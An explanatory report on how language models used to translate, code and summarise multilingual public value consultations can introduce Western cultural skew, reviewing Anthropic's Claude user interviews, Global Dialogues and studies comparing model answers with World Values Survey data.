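# Language and Cultural Skew When Language Models Process Global Value Input

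## How value statements pass through a language model, and where skew can enter

Governments, companies and research groups sometimes ask many people what they value, or what they want from artificial intelligence (AI). When thousands answer in their own words and in many languages, a small staff cannot read everything, so organisers can hand much of the reading to large language models. These programs learn patterns from huge collections of text and can follow written instructions to translate, classify or summarise. A value statement is anything a participant says or writes about what matters to them or what ought to be done. A pipeline is the series of steps that turns value statements into a published result.

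Most language models learned mainly from English text, and when they answer values surveys themselves, their answers tend to resemble those of people in Western societies. Organisers who use these models in a consultation may therefore unintentionally present a Western-leaning result as global. Whether a particular pipeline does this has to be tested. A model might also push answers the other way, toward an outsider's picture of how traditional a country is, or its errors might cancel out.

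### The steps of a pipeline

In an invented consultation, participants say what an AI system should keep in mind when it advises a young person about a career. One participant answers, in a language other than English, "Sit with the elders before you decide." The consultation has seven steps, from choosing participants to combining the results, though real pipelines merge some of them or change their order.

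Organisers first choose participants, perhaps through a survey company or an open web link. A model does little at this stage beyond drafting and translating invitations. It plays a larger part in the next step, when participants are asked questions. It may translate the questions, and it may conduct the interview as a chatbot, writing each new question in response to the previous reply.

The third step is translating the answers. Many organisers want everything in one language before they start work. Translate-first processing turns all statements into English before any analysis. The alternative is to give the original text to a multilingual model. Either way, much depends on how well the model handles the participant's language. This puts low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training models, at a disadvantage. Such a language may still have many speakers, as Schlaepfer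 (2026) points out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have too little presence on the web. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of spoken languages above 7,000 and the number with easily available data at around 1,500.

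To sort statements, the model receives a codebook, a list of categories with definitions, and assigns each statement to a category. Social scientists have long used codebooks with human readers, called coders. A codebook for the career question might contain "personal choice" and "family responsibility". The sentence about the elders could go under personal choice (take advice, then make up your own mind) or family responsibility (the decision is partly theirs), and the definitions may not make clear which applies. Models do not always sort as people would. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested three multilingual models on German answers about why people take part in surveys, using a ready-made set of categories, and concluded that coding by models could produce very different results from coding by humans.

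Software can group statements without a codebook. A model converts each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Software then gathers nearby statements into clusters. Closeness reflects the text from which the embeddings were learned, including its stereotypes. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, illustrate this with an embedding space in which male words lie nearer to words about careers and female words nearer to words about family. In a multilingual consultation, statements may also cluster by language rather than by meaning.

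Next the model summarises each category or cluster, mentioning some statements and dropping others. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) examined model-written summaries of European Parliament debates and, in one test, found a penalty for speaking a lower-resource language, although a speech's position in the running order mattered more. Finally, organisers combine the results. They may simply count categories, or they may have a model rank proposals or draft a single text meant to represent everyone. By this point the model may be working from summaries of translations, without the participants' original sentences.

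### Who takes part, how the question is put, how the answer is processed

When a consultation produces a lopsided result, critics usually look first at who took part. The best-known case of skewed participation comes from psychology. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced the label WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) for the societies that supply most of the discipline's samples. They cite an analysis of leading journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96 percent of subjects came from Western industrialised countries, home to about 12 percent of the world's population. They calculated that a randomly chosen American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to become a research subject as a randomly chosen person outside the West. This imbalance matters more because the comparative studies they reviewed often place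 WEIRD people at the extreme, so they are not typical of humanity. The review left out personal values because researchers already expect those to vary between societies. That variation makes a narrow sample especially damaging in a consultation about values.

Better recruitment does not guarantee that people are answering the same question. In *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, a reply to Henrich and colleagues, Baumard and Sperber (2010) agreed that the imbalance in recruitment was harmful, but argued that some apparently deep cultural differences may come from the experiments. Their example was economic games, in which participants typically divide money under set rules. People in different societies may play differently because they interpret the situation differently, even if there is no deep psychological difference between them. A consultation runs the same risk when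 a question assumes a setting that is familiar to some participants and strange to others, or when a translated word doesn't mean quite the same thing as the original.

Skew can also enter after someone has given an answer. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, used language models to label transcripts of interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The models' errors were not random with respect to the characteristics of the people interviewed. This is bias in the technical sense, rather than noise, because how accurately people's words come through depends on who they are. The models are several generations old, and current ones will have different error rates, so the study is better evidence that the problem can occur than of its present size. Processing fidelity is the degree to which a pipeline's output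 keeps what participants meant, equally well in every language. Translation can cause problems both before and after people answer, because a badly translated question changes what they are answering and a badly translated answer lowers processing fidelity.

A perfectly representative sample can still give a skewed result. Suppose the career consultation recruits 500 people who speak English and 500 who speak another language, matching the proportions in the population it is meant to describe. Among the English speakers, 150 put family responsibility first and 350 put personal choice first. Among the others, 350 put family responsibility first and 150 put personal choice first. The true result is a tie at 500 each.

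Everyone has understood the question, and the model sorts every English statement correctly. But it files 140 of the other group's 350 family statements under personal choice, because "Sit with the elders before you decide" looks much like the familiar advice to gather information before deciding. The report now shows a majority of 640 to 360 for personal choice. The model sorted 860 of the 1,000 statements correctly, and 86 percent accuracy might well pass a quality check. If the 140 mistakes had been split evenly, with 70 in each direction, the report would still have shown the overall tie.

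Quite different faults could have produced the same 640 to 360 split. If the sorting were perfect but the sample had 850 English speakers and 150 others, family responsibility would get 255 votes from the English speakers and 105 from the rest, which again makes 360. The same total would result from a perfect sample and perfect sorting if the question asked what "you personally" would want, and this led 140 of the other group to talk about their own wishes and leave their families out. Readers cannot tell from the published figure which of these happened, and the remedies have little in common. Giving the under-represented group more weight would correct the lopsided sample but would not stop a model from misfiling what that group wrote.

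### A model's own answers and its handling of other people's

Researchers who study language models and culture often ask the models themselves about values. The usual human baseline is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has since covered almost 120 societies. Its interviewers give a representative sample in each country a standardised questionnaire on subjects such as family, religion, work, democracy and gender equality. In most countries the sample includes at least 1,200 adults, according to the International Household Survey Network's survey catalogue. An eighth round started in January 2024, with fieldwork planned through 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. Researchers can ask a model the same or related questions and see which country's respondents its answers resemble.

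*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), a recent example, presented three leading models with ten personal dilemmas, varied the country and the language, and scored 840 replies against the survey's data. On average the models leaned more individualist than the survey's respondents, most of all for Nigeria. For Japan they erred in the other direction, toward a traditional stereotype. Results like these are about advice that models give in their own voice, without any participant's statement as input.

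Processing a participant's statement is a different task from giving advice or answering a survey. The correct category for "Sit with the elders before you decide" depends on what the participant meant, not on whether consulting elders is wise. A model could therefore categorize the statement correctly even if its own advice leans individualist, and it could still mistranslate Tamil even if its survey answers matched the world average exactly.

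Survey answers are a poor predictor even of a model's own behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and then with ordinary tasks such as writing a reference letter or recommending a neighbourhood. On sexism and racism, models with better questionnaire scores tended to behave worse in the tasks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote letters for female candidates that emphasised their warmth and generosity. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questionnaire items may trigger safeguards that a request for a letter does not.

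The pattern is similar for values. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) ranked ten basic values for each of eight open models, once from questionnaires and once from the replies each model was most likely to generate to real users' queries. Rankings from two versions of the questionnaire had an average rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between questionnaires and likely replies was only about 0.3. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.32 between ten models' questionnaire answers and their choices in everyday dilemmas. The correlation for human participants was only 0.41, so people show a gap too. Neither experiment had models process other people's value statements, so the results support only a limited inference that questionnaires,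 which predict a model's own advice this poorly, are also a weak guide to how it translates or sorts such statements.

The associations a model has learned do not reliably predict how it will behave in use. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared bias in embeddings with bias in the applications built on them, across hundreds of trained models, and found no reliable correlation. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports a comparable test of eight current models, using Chilean surnames. When forced to guess, seven of the eight rated people with elite surnames as clearly more likely to have high status than people with common ones. But when the same models scored applications that differed only in surname, an elite surname had practically no effect in five of them, and no model gave it more than a small advantage. The correlation between association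 and decision was 0.20, though eight models are too few to estimate it precisely.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks closer to those in a pipeline. They assigned the models various political personas and had them detect hate speech and classify sentiment in other people's texts. In hate-speech detection, the persona mattered less than model size and the group the speech targeted, and a persona's position on a political map did not translate simply into bias in the task. However, an assigned persona is only a stand-in for a leaning acquired in training.

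A model's own leanings may still affect a consultation. They come from the same training as its ability to translate and sort, and they can affect the output most where a statement is open to interpretation. Abdullah X cites an older benchmark, BBQ, built on the idea that a model can rely on the evidence when a question contains enough information, but may fall back on a stereotype when it doesn't. Value statements are often short and vague. "Respect" on its own, or a line about elders, gives a model very little to go on, and it could fill in the rest with a Western default. Survey results like those in *When AI Speaks* are therefore a good reason to test a pipeline, but they don't replace testing it.

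Direct evidence of skew comes from giving models other people's statements to label. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated with language models an experiment first done on human coders. They found that naming a political party changed whether models judged a statement positive, negative or neutral. The human coders had shown this bias only with extreme parties, but the models also showed it with centre-left and centre-right parties. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on six labelling tasks. When labelling a text's stance, all three softened strong political judgements toward neutral. When labelling harmful content, some avoided the harmful label and others used it too often. A consultation that relied on such a model would report strongly held views as milder than they were. If people in some cultures state their views more forcefully than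 people in others, their views would be distorted more.

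## How recent global consultations have used language models

Large consultations already use models to label answers from dozens of countries at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewed its users around the world in December 2025. Participants talked only to a model. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research lab, has run a series called Global Dialogues since 2024, in which participants read and vote on one another's answers, often in translation.

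### Anthropic's interviews with Claude users

Over one week, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about AI, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 in *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The company believes this is the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever conducted. The largest earlier studies it found had about 60,000 participants each.

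A version of Claude did the interviewing. According to Anthropic, in studies that use this tool, researchers set the goals, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers revise it. Claude then talks to each participant in their own language. In the December study, it asked everyone a set list of questions and improvised follow-ups. People said what AI would do for them if they "could wave a magic wand", whether AI had taken any step in that direction, and what developments would go against their hopes or values.

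Claude's follow-up questions affected the results. Many people began with productivity at work, then moved on to something else when Claude asked what they hoped it would bring them. Some who wanted help with email really wanted more time with their families. Good interviewers ask such questions, but a person's final category then depends partly on how far the interviewer pressed, and Claude may not press equally in every language. The Decoder reports an Anthropic analysis in which Claude's manner varied by language.

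Classifiers built on Claude then sorted the conversations, giving each person one label for their main hope from nine categories. The largest category was "professional excellence" (18.8 percent), followed by "personal transformation" (13.7 percent) and "life management" (13.5 percent). Each person could receive several labels for concerns, and the average was 2.3. The most common concern was unreliability (26.7 percent), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3 percent) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9 percent). About 11 percent had no concerns.

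A single label has to leave something out. Anthropic noticed, for instance, that people in East Asia often linked financial independence to duties toward their parents, which the category's name doesn't show. Results also depend on the scope of the count. In the same interviews, classifiers found that 27 percent of people mentioned unreliability when answering the question about unwelcome developments, while 37 percent felt, at any point in the interview, that unreliability got in the way of good decisions.

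Many of the regional differences that Anthropic reports are smaller than that ten-point gap. Personal transformation was the main hope of 19 percent of people in East Asia, compared with 14 percent overall. Governance worried 18 percent of people in North America, compared with 15 percent overall. About 10,000 participants came from East Asia, and a random sample of that size would have a margin of error below one percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain a five-point difference. But a classifier that classified Korean or Japanese answers slightly differently from English ones could produce that difference by putting five more answers in every hundred into the category. The difference may well be real, but readers need accuracy figures for each language to know.

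Anthropic rated each transcript from 1 to 7 for overall sentiment toward AI, and 67 percent scored 5 or higher. People in South America, Africa and much of Asia were more positive than those in Europe and the United States. Anthropic offers several explanations, including that Claude users in poorer countries may be unusually keen early adopters and that AI has not yet visibly entered many people's work there. These explanations all concern the participants and their circumstances, but the differences could also come from uneven scoring across languages.

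The sample also limits what the percentages can describe, because everyone interviewed already used Claude and chose to take part. By Anthropic's rounded totals, about 38,000 participants, nearly half, came from North America and Western Europe, while about 2,000 came from Sub-Saharan Africa. Fewer than 1,000 came from Central Asia, though the article still reports separate percentages for it. Soon after publication, Anthropic changed "people" to the more accurate "interviewees" in a sentence about how people view AI.

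Anthropic describes the tasks it gave Claude, defines the categories, gives the English wording of the main questions, and refers readers to an appendix for more on methods and limitations. The main article does not specify whether the classifiers read the original answers or English translations, and it gives no accuracy figures by language. Claude also selected representative quotes. Those from Japan, South Korea and Colombia appear in English, so at least some were presumably translated. Staff reviewed the selected quotes by hand to remove identifying details, which would not necessarily catch translation errors.

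*What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), a second analysis of the interviews, required more inference by Claude. Claude inferred people's occupations from passing remarks and judged from their own words whether they thought their jobs were at risk. Anthropic warns that these inferences could be wrong because the interviewer hadn't asked about many of these topics directly. Claude could infer a career stage for only about half of the participants, and 42 percent gave no clear indication of how AI had affected their productivity. If people in some cultures talk about their jobs to a stranger more readily than people in others, they will have more influence on such results, even if Claude reads every language equally well.

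### Global Dialogues

The first Global Dialogues pilot asked 1,200 people in 68 countries forty questions in eight languages, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2024* review. The organisers wanted a consultation they could repeat cheaply. They estimated that an in-person deliberative poll costs $1 million to $2 million, that a global assembly costs over $10 million, and that the pilot was 10 to 100 times cheaper.

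Regular rounds began in 2025 with two partner companies, Prolific, which recruits participants online, and Remesh, which runs the platform where they talk. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), published by Prolific, describes rounds of 1,000 people from more than 70 countries, held every two months in seven languages. The Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, reports six dialogues and over 10,000 participants. Six rounds of 1,000 would total 6,000, so the higher figure must include larger rounds or other activities.

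Prolific divides the sample among world regions by population. Southeast Asia has about 8.5 percent of the world's people, so it gets about 85 places. Even with perfect random sampling, a percentage from 85 people has a margin of error of around 11 points. Where participants are hard to find, Prolific accepts people from any country in the region, first come, first served. The average is about 14 people per country, enough to bring in a wide range of views but far too few to describe a country.

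Participants on Remesh answer open questions in their own words. According to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), they then vote on whether they agree with other participants' statements and choose between pairs of statements. Remesh uses these votes and a proprietary predictive algorithm to rank the answers by consensus. Participants therefore have a part in the analysis that Anthropic's interviewees did not have, because their votes help decide which statements rank highest.

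Participants often vote on translations of each other's answers. The organisers machine-translate the questions in advance, and people then adapt them for each culture. The platform translates the answers automatically during the session, and Banks mentions no human review of these translations. Remesh's help page *Multi-Language Conversations* explains that each participant sees the others' answers in their own chosen language, while moderators and analysts see everything in one primary language.

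Suppose someone in such a session writes "Sit with the elders before you decide" in their own language, and the English version reads "Ask older people for advice." English speakers might agree with that, and the platform would record support across languages for a weaker proposal than the one its author made. A poor translation could also reduce support for a statement that people would have liked. Analysts can check the original answer later, because Remesh exports it beside the translation. The votes are harder to correct, since people voted on the wording they saw. Anthropic's interviews don't have this problem, because nobody was responding to a translation of someone else's answer, and the company could sort the original conversations again with a better model.

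Offering only seven languages across more than 70 countries also means that many participants probably answer in a second language. Remesh allows up to ten languages per session, and anyone whose language is missing must choose one from the list. A Yoruba speaker who answers in English may create no translation problem but may say less, or say it differently, than they would have in Yoruba.

Some Global Dialogues results come from fixed-option questions, so mistranslated answers can't affect them, but mistranslated questions can. Small changes in wording may matter even in English. The review of 2025 reports that 58 percent of participants agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. Agnew, the project's research director, reports 37 percent agreement with a nearly identical claim about "government representatives". The wording may explain the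 gap, or the two figures may come from different rounds. Neither account includes the full question.

Agnew also describes a sharp cultural divide over whether AI might be conscious, with Arabic-speaking regions rejecting the idea and Southern Europe more open to it. Because the divide follows a language boundary, readers would need to know how "conscious" was translated into Arabic before treating the divide as a difference in belief. The project plans to use the answers as "ground truth" for testing how well models predict the views of different groups. Any translation error in the answers would then become part of the standard, and a model that correctly predicted participants' real views could be scored as wrong.

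The Collective Intelligence Project has opened its dataset to anyone, and according to its *Global Dialogues Challenge* page, more than 500 people from 30 countries have already built on it. If the released files include the original answers and each voter's language, an outside researcher could compare a statement's support among people who read the original with its support among people who read a translation. A gap wouldn't prove that the translation was at fault, since views can differ between language groups anyway, but it would show which statements to check by hand.

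### Consultations with narrower reach

The United Nations has used Remesh since 2020. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* reports more than 60 UN dialogues, in countries including Yemen, Iraq, Haiti and Bolivia. Some supported formal diplomacy, such as the ceasefire negotiations in Libya, where a mistranslated answer could do more harm than in an opinion study. Language problems can arise even within one country, since some countries, such as Bolivia, have several widely spoken languages.

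In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI chatbot. They used Polis, an online tool that groups participants by how they vote, so the grouping doesn't require software to interpret what they wrote. Researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. The rewording could still change the meaning, even with little or no translation. The Collective Intelligence Project later built on this work in a platform that lets communities shape their own models.

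According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* page, OpenAI was among the organisations that promised to take account of public views from an earlier series of assemblies. In August 2025 it published its "collective alignment" work, which compared the preferences of more than 1,000 people in various countries with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked different model answers to the same prompt and explained their choices. The rankings need no translation once participants have understood the answers, but the written explanations may, like any other value statements.

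A survey can avoid free text. Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov question 51,993 Americans in late 2025, weighted the sample to match the census, and published margins of error. People chose their hopes from a list of 17 and their fears from a list of 20. Sixty-four percent were worried about job loss, whereas only about 25 percent of North Americans in the Claude interviews raised jobs or the economy. Differences between Claude users and the general public can't fully explain this gap, because 54 percent of surveyed Americans who used AI at work every day were also worried. People will tick worries on a list that they wouldn't have raised themselves. Fixed lists remove the risk that a model misreads an answer, but they let the organisers decide in advance what people can say.

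### What the organisers disclose

| Consultation | What the organisers describe | What a reader needs to judge processing fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude user interviews, 2025 | Main questions, category definitions, the tasks given to Claude, rounded regional totals | Whether classifiers read originals or translations; their agreement with human coders in each language; checks on translated quotes |
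| Global Dialogues, 2024–25 | Recruitment by region, number of languages, human adaptation of questions, live machine translation of answers | Question wording in every language; human ratings of translated answers; votes broken down by the language of author and voter |
| Public constitution, 2023 | Proposals and votes by Americans, which researchers edited into principles | A comparison of the final principles with the original statements |
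| OpenAI's collective alignment work, 2025 | Rankings of model answers, with written reasons | The languages people read and wrote in; how OpenAI processed the written reasons |

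## Whose values language models resemble when nobody specifies a culture

Organisers publish little about how accurately their models handle each language, so worries about Western skew rest mostly on studies of the models' own answers to values surveys. In most of these studies, the models' answers resemble those of people in rich Western countries. The results differ much more on how close the match is, and some of the most quotable numbers depend on choices that have little to do with culture.

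### Measuring the distance between a model and a country

Researchers usually give the model a survey question with numbered options and ask it to reply with one number. They can ask the question many times and count the replies, or read the probability the model assigns to each option. Both methods produce a share for each option, which can be compared with the share of people in each country who chose it.

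The World Values Survey asks people how strongly they agree that making their parents proud has been one of their main goals in life. Suppose the answers, in percent, look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Country B | 20 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Model | 10 | 45 | 35 | 10 |

Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, compared such answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to move, and how far, to turn one row into another. To turn Country A's row into the model's, 40 percent of people must move between "strongly agree" and "agree", 25 percent between "agree" and "disagree", and 5 percent between "disagree" and "strongly disagree". The average move is therefore 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.70 steps per person. The most anyone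 could move is three steps, so dividing by three gives a distance of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Country B the sum is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.15, and the distance is 0.05, so the model is much closer to Country B on this question. Qi and colleagues averaged the distance over 47 questions for each of 64 countries and territories.

One country is always nearest to the model, even when the model resembles none of them. If the model in the example always replied "agree", its distance would be 0.25 from Country A and 0.23 from Country B. Country B would still be slightly nearer, even though no real population answers unanimously.

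### Early results with GPT models

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT and collected 1,000 answers to each question. They compared these with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. Across 262 survey variables, GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of countries that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. Answers from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest from GPT's.

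The study's best-known figure is a correlation of -0.70 between a country's cultural distance from the United States and its similarity to GPT. Similarity was measured as the correlation between people's average answers in that country and GPT's, and cultural distance came from an existing measure available for 49 of the countries. Similarity to GPT tended to fall as cultural distance rose, and cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in similarity between countries (0.70 squared is 0.49). The figure does not show how well GPT matches Americans, because a model that matched Americans poorly and everyone else worse could produce the same correlation.

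Similarity to GPT correlated even more strongly with wealth (0.85 for income per person on a logarithmic scale). Qi and colleagues later used GPT-3.5 to try to separate the effects of each part of the WEIRD label. When they held the other characteristics constant, national income best predicted a close match, followed by being Western. Education, industrialisation and democracy had no reliable independent effect. When the researchers told the model which country to answer for, it matched a group containing Russia and major East Asian countries about as well as a mostly Western group. Comparing Westerners with East Asians, a common shortcut in psychology, could therefore miss the populations that models match worst.

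The populations closest to GPT may still have been quite different from it. Atari and colleagues also reduced the survey to fewer statistical dimensions, and GPT was an outlier from the human populations on two of them. In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) found that models have a strong bias and little variation on any one topic, but that the bias changes randomly from one topic to the next. On this view, a model has a mixture of leanings that belongs to no human group, and its nearest country may depend on which questions the researcher chose. Qi and colleagues noticed a similar lack of variation, and stayed with GPT-3.5 partly because newer models such as GPT-4 tended to give extreme probabilities, much like the invented model that always agrees.

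Purely random errors would not explain the correlation of -0.70, however, because they would not be expected to correlate with cultural distance. Both findings can be true if GPT differed from every human population but differed less from Western ones.

Also in 2023, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al.) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. It lets researchers compare a model with people in many countries on a wider range of subjects. Durmus and colleagues found that models represented some countries better than others, and that gaps remained even when the prompt named the country.

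Later work with the same dataset gives reason for caution about such comparisons. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 of its questions, for which they had answers from 15 countries. They listed the options in ascending or descending order and asked for either a number or the full text of the answer. These changes don't alter a question's meaning, but they often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries. A researcher who tried only one format could therefore match a model to the wrong countries.

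Khan and colleagues also re-examined earlier research in which models had to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. That research's main findings did not hold up once models could say they were indifferent, since without that option any answer would look like a preference.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao et al., 2024) placed five GPT models on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. The map condenses answers to ten survey questions, on subjects such as God, abortion, trust and national pride, into two scores for each country. One score runs from survival (roughly, an emphasis on security) to self-expression (an emphasis on personal freedom), and the other from traditional to secular values. Among 107 countries, the models clustered near the English-speaking and Protestant European ones. Prompting the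 models to answer as a person from a given country brought them closer to most countries but did not remove the bias toward English-speaking and Protestant European values.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated this with twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, several Chinese models and one trained for Arabic speakers. Ten of the twelve answered enough questions to appear on the map, and all ten were in the self-expression half. Their average position was close to the one Tao and colleagues had reported. Of the other two, Llama 3.1 refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion, and the Arabic model refused to answer questions about national pride. These questions are among those that best distinguish cultures, so refusals remove especially useful evidence.

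The exact positions were much less reliable. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much the answer varied when they repeated the same prompt and how much it varied across 30 versions of the prompt. They added the two figures and divided the total by the spread between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, meaning that the noise was greater than the difference between models. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other.

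This ratio tests whether researchers can tell models apart, not whether the whole group leans one way. A lean shared by all ten models is harder to dismiss as noise than one model appearing more Dutch than another. But Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, so their results don't show whether the same lean would appear in other languages.

### Later models, including Chinese ones

Models made in China also lean American, so the lean is probably not just a result of most early studies testing American models. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten American and ten Chinese models a questionnaire on moral attitudes and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the survey questions, the lean was slightly weaker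 in the Chinese models, but the effect of a model's origin was only about a tenth the size of the overall lean. Asking in Chinese reduced the lean only slightly.

Haslett and colleagues compared the models with individual people as well as with national averages, which showed how much people within a country differ. On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants. The models' lean toward Americans was substantially larger, so variation among Chinese people cannot explain it. Still, a national average is a poor guide to any one participant's views. If someone in China tells a consultation that young people should choose their own careers, an accurate pipeline records that view, however far it is from the Chinese average.

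The choice of questionnaire and countries can also change which country a model appears to resemble. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a survey based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions and compared them with six countries (China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States). Five models, including GPT-5 and the Chinese DeepSeek V3.1, came closest to the United States. But GPT-4, which Tao and colleagues had placed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries, came closest to Iran. This means only that GPT-4 was nearer to Iran than to the other five countries in the study.

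Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models (Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) 101 survey questions in seven languages. When the prompt named no country, the models' average distance from people who had answered the survey in the same language was between 0.32 and 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that distance was unavoidable, because each model gave one answer per question while people's answers were spread over several. Asking in a local language did not generally help, and three of the four models gave answers slightly farther from local people's than their English answers were.

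### An audit of advice in ten countries

Many people ask chatbots for advice, but they rarely ask them to fill in surveys. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, published in April 2026, the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata tested what Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash would advise on ten dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, a student wanted to leave a degree that their parents had chosen and gone into debt to pay for. In another, an eldest child had a job offer abroad while their ageing parents needed support.

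The audit posed dilemmas as if from users in ten countries. For nine of these, each model received every dilemma three times, once in the local language, once in the local language with a sentence naming the country, and once in English with the same sentence. For the United States, it received each dilemma once, in English, with no country named. This produced 840 replies. (The abstract counts seven languages, though the list of countries contains nine.) For 540 of the replies, the prompt named the user's country, so the audit only partly tests what models do by default.

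Two other models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Venkata averaged the two scores and subtracted the country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question, converted to the same scale. On average, the replies were 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. By country, it was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85, and was 0.82 for India. The replies for Japan were 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers, which Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of Japan as traditional and group-minded.

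The language of the question had a small effect that differed between models. When users named their country, Claude's replies were about 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English. Gemini's were about 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4 showed no reliable difference. Google Translate produced the local-language prompts, and nobody checked them by translating them back. A phrase that sounded more formal or dutiful in Hindi than in English could have changed the advice.

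Using models as scorers adds another uncertainty. Llama and DeepSeek may share the leanings of the models they scored. Their instructions also named the user's country, which could have affected their scores. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.58, and no native speakers scored a sample for comparison.

The anchors are a more serious problem, because the differences between countries depend heavily on them. The audit's tables make it possible to separate the two parts of each gap:

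| User's country | Average score of replies | Average anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | -0.43 |

(Differences of 0.01 are due to rounding.) Nigerian and Japanese users received similarly individualist advice, but their results are in opposite directions because one country's anchor is low and the other's is high. Indian users received the most balanced advice, with an average close to the midpoint of 3.

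The audit identifies its five anchors by question number, but only the number for religion matches its description in the survey's questionnaire. The question used for deference to authority is about confidence in the government, the one for gender roles is about confidence in universities, the one for divorce is about whether greater respect for authority would be good, and the one for obedience is about whether men make better business executives. The country results suggest that these are not labelling errors. On "authority", China is at the collectivist extreme and Mexico at the individualist one. That would make sense for trust in government, since Wedgwood and colleagues note that trust in institutions is well above average in China.

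The conversion to a five-point scale also looks wrong. Several countries have anchors of exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which Venkata explains as averages at the end of the survey's scale. That would require every respondent in the country to have chosen the same extreme answer. More likely, the calculation stretched the scale to fit the countries with the lowest and highest averages, which would exaggerate the differences between them. India's anchor for women's careers is 2.08 in the text but 1.00 in the table.

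The reply scores don't depend on the anchors, and they still show that three models gave mostly individualist advice, except to Indian users. How far that advice departs from local values is much less certain. The gaps of +1.85 for Nigeria and -0.43 for Japan should not be treated as measurements of it until someone repeats the audit with the right survey questions. Even the replies to American users were more individualist than their anchor, which could mean that the models are more individualist than Americans or only that the two scales don't correspond.

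### From giving answers to reading them

None of these researchers asked a model to process a participant's statement. That task differs from answering a survey or giving advice, so the 0.76-point gap in advice can't be converted into a percentage of misfiled statements.

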